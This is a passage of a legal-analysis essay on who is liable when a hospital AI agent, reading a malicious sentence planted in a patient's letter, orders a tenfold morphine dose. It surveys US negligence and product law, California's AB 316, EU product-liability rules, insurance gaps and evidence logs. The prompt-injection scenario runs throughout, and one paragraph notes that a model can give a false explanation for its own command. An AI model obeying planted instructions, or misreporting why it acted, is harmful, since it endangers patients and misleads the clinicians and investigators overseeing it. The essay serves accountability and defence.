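The vendor would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the malicious sentence, because it sold the agent for use with patients and specialists had been publishing warnings about prompt injection for years. American courts generally don't let a defendant escape liability because a criminal also contributed to the harm, if the crime was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against.

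Whether software counts as a product is less certain. Courts have often treated it as a service or as information, to which strict product rules don't apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. The patient can sue the vendor for negligence whether or not software counts as a product.

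The model's developer is less directly connected to the injury. Under the usual rule, a company that supplies a component that isn't defective isn't liable for what a customer builds with it, unless the company played a substantial part in designing the product. The patient would have to show that the model was defective, perhaps because it was much more vulnerable to prompt injection than competing models. That would be difficult as long as every model sometimes fails to resist these attacks. Her case would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model for controlling treatment or helped the vendor connect it to the device.

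The FDA's proposed confidential file on AI models would not transfer a device vendor's regulatory duties to the model's developer. The vendor would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A court deciding an injury claim would still look at what each company knew and did.

### The hospital and the nurse

The hospital made more decisions than anyone else. It chose the agent, connected it to a pump whose maker had not approved the combination, and kept a dose limit that was wrong for the ward. It also employs the nurse, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service, so the patient would sue the hospital for negligence rather than for a product defect.

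*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods on UpDoc's clearance, advises healthcare providers to define which actions an AI may take alone and which need a physician, and to document how people oversee it. That is good advice, but a patient who sues can also use the written rules as evidence. If the hospital's policy required a doctor to confirm every large increase in morphine and the software never asked for confirmation, her lawyer would show the jury the policy and the evidence that it wasn't followed.

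A court would compare the nurse's conduct with what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. An expert witness would probably testify that a careful nurse checks the doctor's order before multiplying a morphine dose by ten. Her lawyer would reply that the hospital sent her dozens of approval requests a shift and that the screen showed neither the old dose nor the new one. If she had no real chance to notice the error, her approval shouldn't protect the hospital, and it is a poor reason to make her the main defendant.

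The patient's lawyer could cite *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) to show that a careless supervisor doesn't automatically clear the company that built the automation. In that case, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car killed a woman at the roadside. He was supposed to be supervising the car, but the Florida jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to him. However, a driver who looks away is easier to blame than a nurse who looked at an uninformative screen, and the case is only one jury's verdict.

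### California removes one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an agent alone caused an overdose because nobody told it to give one. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which in the example would include the developer, the vendor and the hospital. None of them may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes systems whose outputs can influence physical environments, so it covers an agent that operates a pump. The rule does not cover the pump maker unless it also developed, modified or used the AI. A pump maker that did none of these has little need to argue that the AI acted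 autonomously.

The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because the patient must still prove negligence or a defect. Defendants may still argue about causation, foreseeability and how fault should be divided. The vendor could say, for example, that the hospital's dose limit caused the injury, or that nobody could have predicted this type of attack. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Baker Botts's description of the prohibition as "narrow but targeted" seems right.

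Courts may reach the same result without a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, and the decision doesn't bind American courts, but a judge would probably find the argument no more convincing if an agent had caused an overdose.

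### Who pays when several parties are at fault?

Suppose the jury awards the patient $10 million, made up of $6 million for medical care and lost earnings and $4 million for suffering. It assigns 45 per cent of the fault to the hospital, including the nurse's share, 35 per cent to the vendor, 15 per cent to the pump maker and 5 per cent to the developer. The vendor is bankrupt and uninsured.

The patient's loss then depends on the state. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, she loses the vendor's $3.5 million. Other states let her collect the whole award from any defendant, so she can recover it all from the hospital. In California, the other defendants must cover the vendor's share of her financial losses but not its share of the damages for her suffering. She would lose 35 per cent of the $4 million awarded for suffering, or $1.4 million, before applying California's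 separate cap on such damages in malpractice cases.

Contracts can move these costs between the companies. The hospital could require the vendor to indemnify it, which means reimbursing it for claims the agent causes. But software vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital paid $200,000 a year, an indemnity under that cap would cover 2 per cent of the award. The hospital should therefore negotiate a much higher cap for injuries to patients and require the vendor to carry matching insurance. A contract between the two can't take away the patient's right to sue the vendor, because she never signed it.

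If the vendor's contract with the developer forbids using the model to control treatment, the vendor may have no claim against the developer, and the developer has a good argument that it never intended this use.

Gaps between insurance policies can leave a hospital without cover. Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury, and other liability policies may exclude harm that begins with a cyberattack, so an overdose caused by malicious text could fall under both exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. A hospital whose insurer adopts one may have no general liability cover for the agent and would depend on its malpractice policy. McGuireWoods advises providers to review their malpractice cover and vendor contracts. Before connecting the agent, the hospital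 should ask its insurers whether they would cover an overdose caused by malicious text, and get the answer in writing.

### False claims about security

A company can also owe money when nobody has been hurt. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money. A whistleblower can start the case and keep part of what the government recovers.

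Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities. The department alleged that the company did so without an adequate security programme, while claiming that the software met security standards. The whistleblower, a former employee, received $1.9 million of that. Illumina didn't admit liability and no court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement shows that the government is willing to pursue such claims but doesn't establish what the law requires.

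Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* notes that the case relied on the FDA's older quality system rules and didn't mention section 524B. The law firm expects that newer statute to give prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases, because it requires manufacturers to make specific statements about security when they apply to sell a device.

The pump maker in the example could face such a case if it had sold pumps to a veterans' hospital and claimed that they rejected unsafe commands, knowing that they didn't. An honest mistake wouldn't be enough, nor would a false statement that didn't affect the government's decision to pay. Any money would go to the government and the whistleblower. The injured patient would still need her own lawsuit, although documents from the government's case might help her win it.

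### The European Union's new rules

In the European Union, the patient would have a clearer claim against the vendor. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Like the 1985 directive, it makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It also says explicitly that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or on a remote server. The agent is therefore a product, and the model inside it is a component. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

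Several of its rules fit the overdose closely.

- Security. A court must consider the security requirements that bear on safety when it decides whether a product is defective. A stranger's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, so the vendor can't subtract a share for whoever wrote the sentence.
- Updates. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control.
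- Proof. If the patient makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption.
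- Contracts. A manufacturer can't exclude or limit its liability to the patient by contract.

The hospital's liability is less certain. The directive covers products, and the hospital provides a service, so the patient would normally rely on national negligence or medical law. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. The patient could argue that the hospital did this when it connected an agent to the pump. No court has yet interpreted this rule for AI agents.

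The device and the agent could also fall under different directives, depending on when each was sold. An infusion pump sold in 2020 stays under the old directive, while an agent sold in 2027 comes under the new one. A large enough software update can count as placing a modified product on the market, so a change of model might bring an older agent under the new rules.

A directive applies to disputes between patients and companies through national law, and the 27 member states have until December 9 to pass the necessary laws. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its old law still governs a suit against a private company, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might then have a claim against the state for acting too late. Her lawyer would have to check the national statute before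 relying on any of the rules above.

A July 2026 amendment postponed separate safety duties under the EU's AI Act to December 2, 2027 for many high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Should developers or clinicians answer for the AI?

American doctors' groups have been trying to settle this question before a court does. In October 2026, when comments on the FDA's discussion paper were due, provider groups urged the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. Their main reason, according to Vaidya, is that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group,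 also called for manufacturer accountability.

The best argument for this view is that the vendor is better able to prevent the harm. The nurse can't inspect the model, test it against thousands of malicious letters or repair it. The vendor can do at least some of this, and one improvement protects every hospital that uses the agent. If the vendor has to pay for injuries, it has a reason to make that improvement. In its advice to the US health department, the Medical Group Management Association opposed policies that shift liability onto medical groups for technology developed elsewhere, according to AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*. The American Medical Association (AMA) says that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to use AI.

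The best argument for holding hospitals and clinicians responsible is that they control how the tool is used. The vendor doesn't know which ward the patient is on, what limit the hospital set or how many requests the nurse has to approve. A hospital that paid nothing for its own mistakes would have less reason to set the limit properly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the FDA's risk ratings should reflect the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews it. The Chamber didn't ask the FDA to make clinicians pay, but companies could use the same reasoning in court to shift blame towards the reviewer.

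Some people want to divide the responsibility. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that healthcare institutions should vet the tools and use them responsibly. The FDA's paper leans toward dividing the monitoring too. *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from Medmarc, which insures device makers, notes that the paper also mentions healthcare institutions, payers and standards bodies as possible monitors.

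Dividing responsibility by control seems fairest. In the example, the vendor should be responsible for an agent that followed a stranger's instruction, and the hospital for the dose limit and the uninformative screen. The nurse had the least control. But an injured patient may spend years in court while the vendor and hospital argue over who controlled what, so the patient needs to be able to collect compensation from one of them before they settle that dispute.

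The FDA also can't settle the question alone, because state courts decide who compensates the patient. The FDA can only decide what manufacturers must test, monitor and report. Stricter federal review could even hurt the provider groups. If the FDA required premarket approval for agents that control treatment, vendors might gain the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. The patient would then have fewer companies to sue, and her lawyer would focus on the hospital and the nurse.

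### The logs that would prove what happened

All these arguments depend on knowing what the agent read and did. The morphine case needs at least six records.

| What the lawyers need to know | Record | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | The exact text the model received, including its instructions | Vendor |
| Which model was running | Version and settings | Vendor and developer |
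| What the agent requested | The command, with its values and time | Vendor and hospital |
| What the nurse saw | A copy of the approval screen, and how long it was open | Hospital |
| Which limits applied | The pump's settings and every change to them | Hospital |
| What the patient received | The pump's own record of doses | Hospital |

A record of the command alone would make it look as if the agent, or the nurse who approved it, made a mistake. Only the first record shows the malicious sentence. The vendor should store the text itself rather than a link to the letter, since someone may later correct or delete the letter in the patient's file.

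The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. A model can give a plausible reason for a command that had a different cause, as happened in the experimental greenhouse. An expert could instead run the same version of the model many times on the saved text, with and without the suspicious sentence. If the model requested the tenfold dose in 38 of 100 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence very probably caused the overdose. This test is impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version, so the vendor's contract should require the developer to keep it available for as long as a patient can sue.

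Unsynchronized clocks can also mislead a court. If the pump's clock is three minutes slow, its log may show the dose rising before the nurse approved it, and the hospital could seem to have let the agent act without permission. The hospital should synchronize the clocks, or at least record the difference between them.

American law requires each party to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably likely. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is usually lawful, and the patient's family might not suspect the agent for months. The hospital should therefore save all six records automatically after any serious overdose, where neither the agent nor the vendor can alter them.
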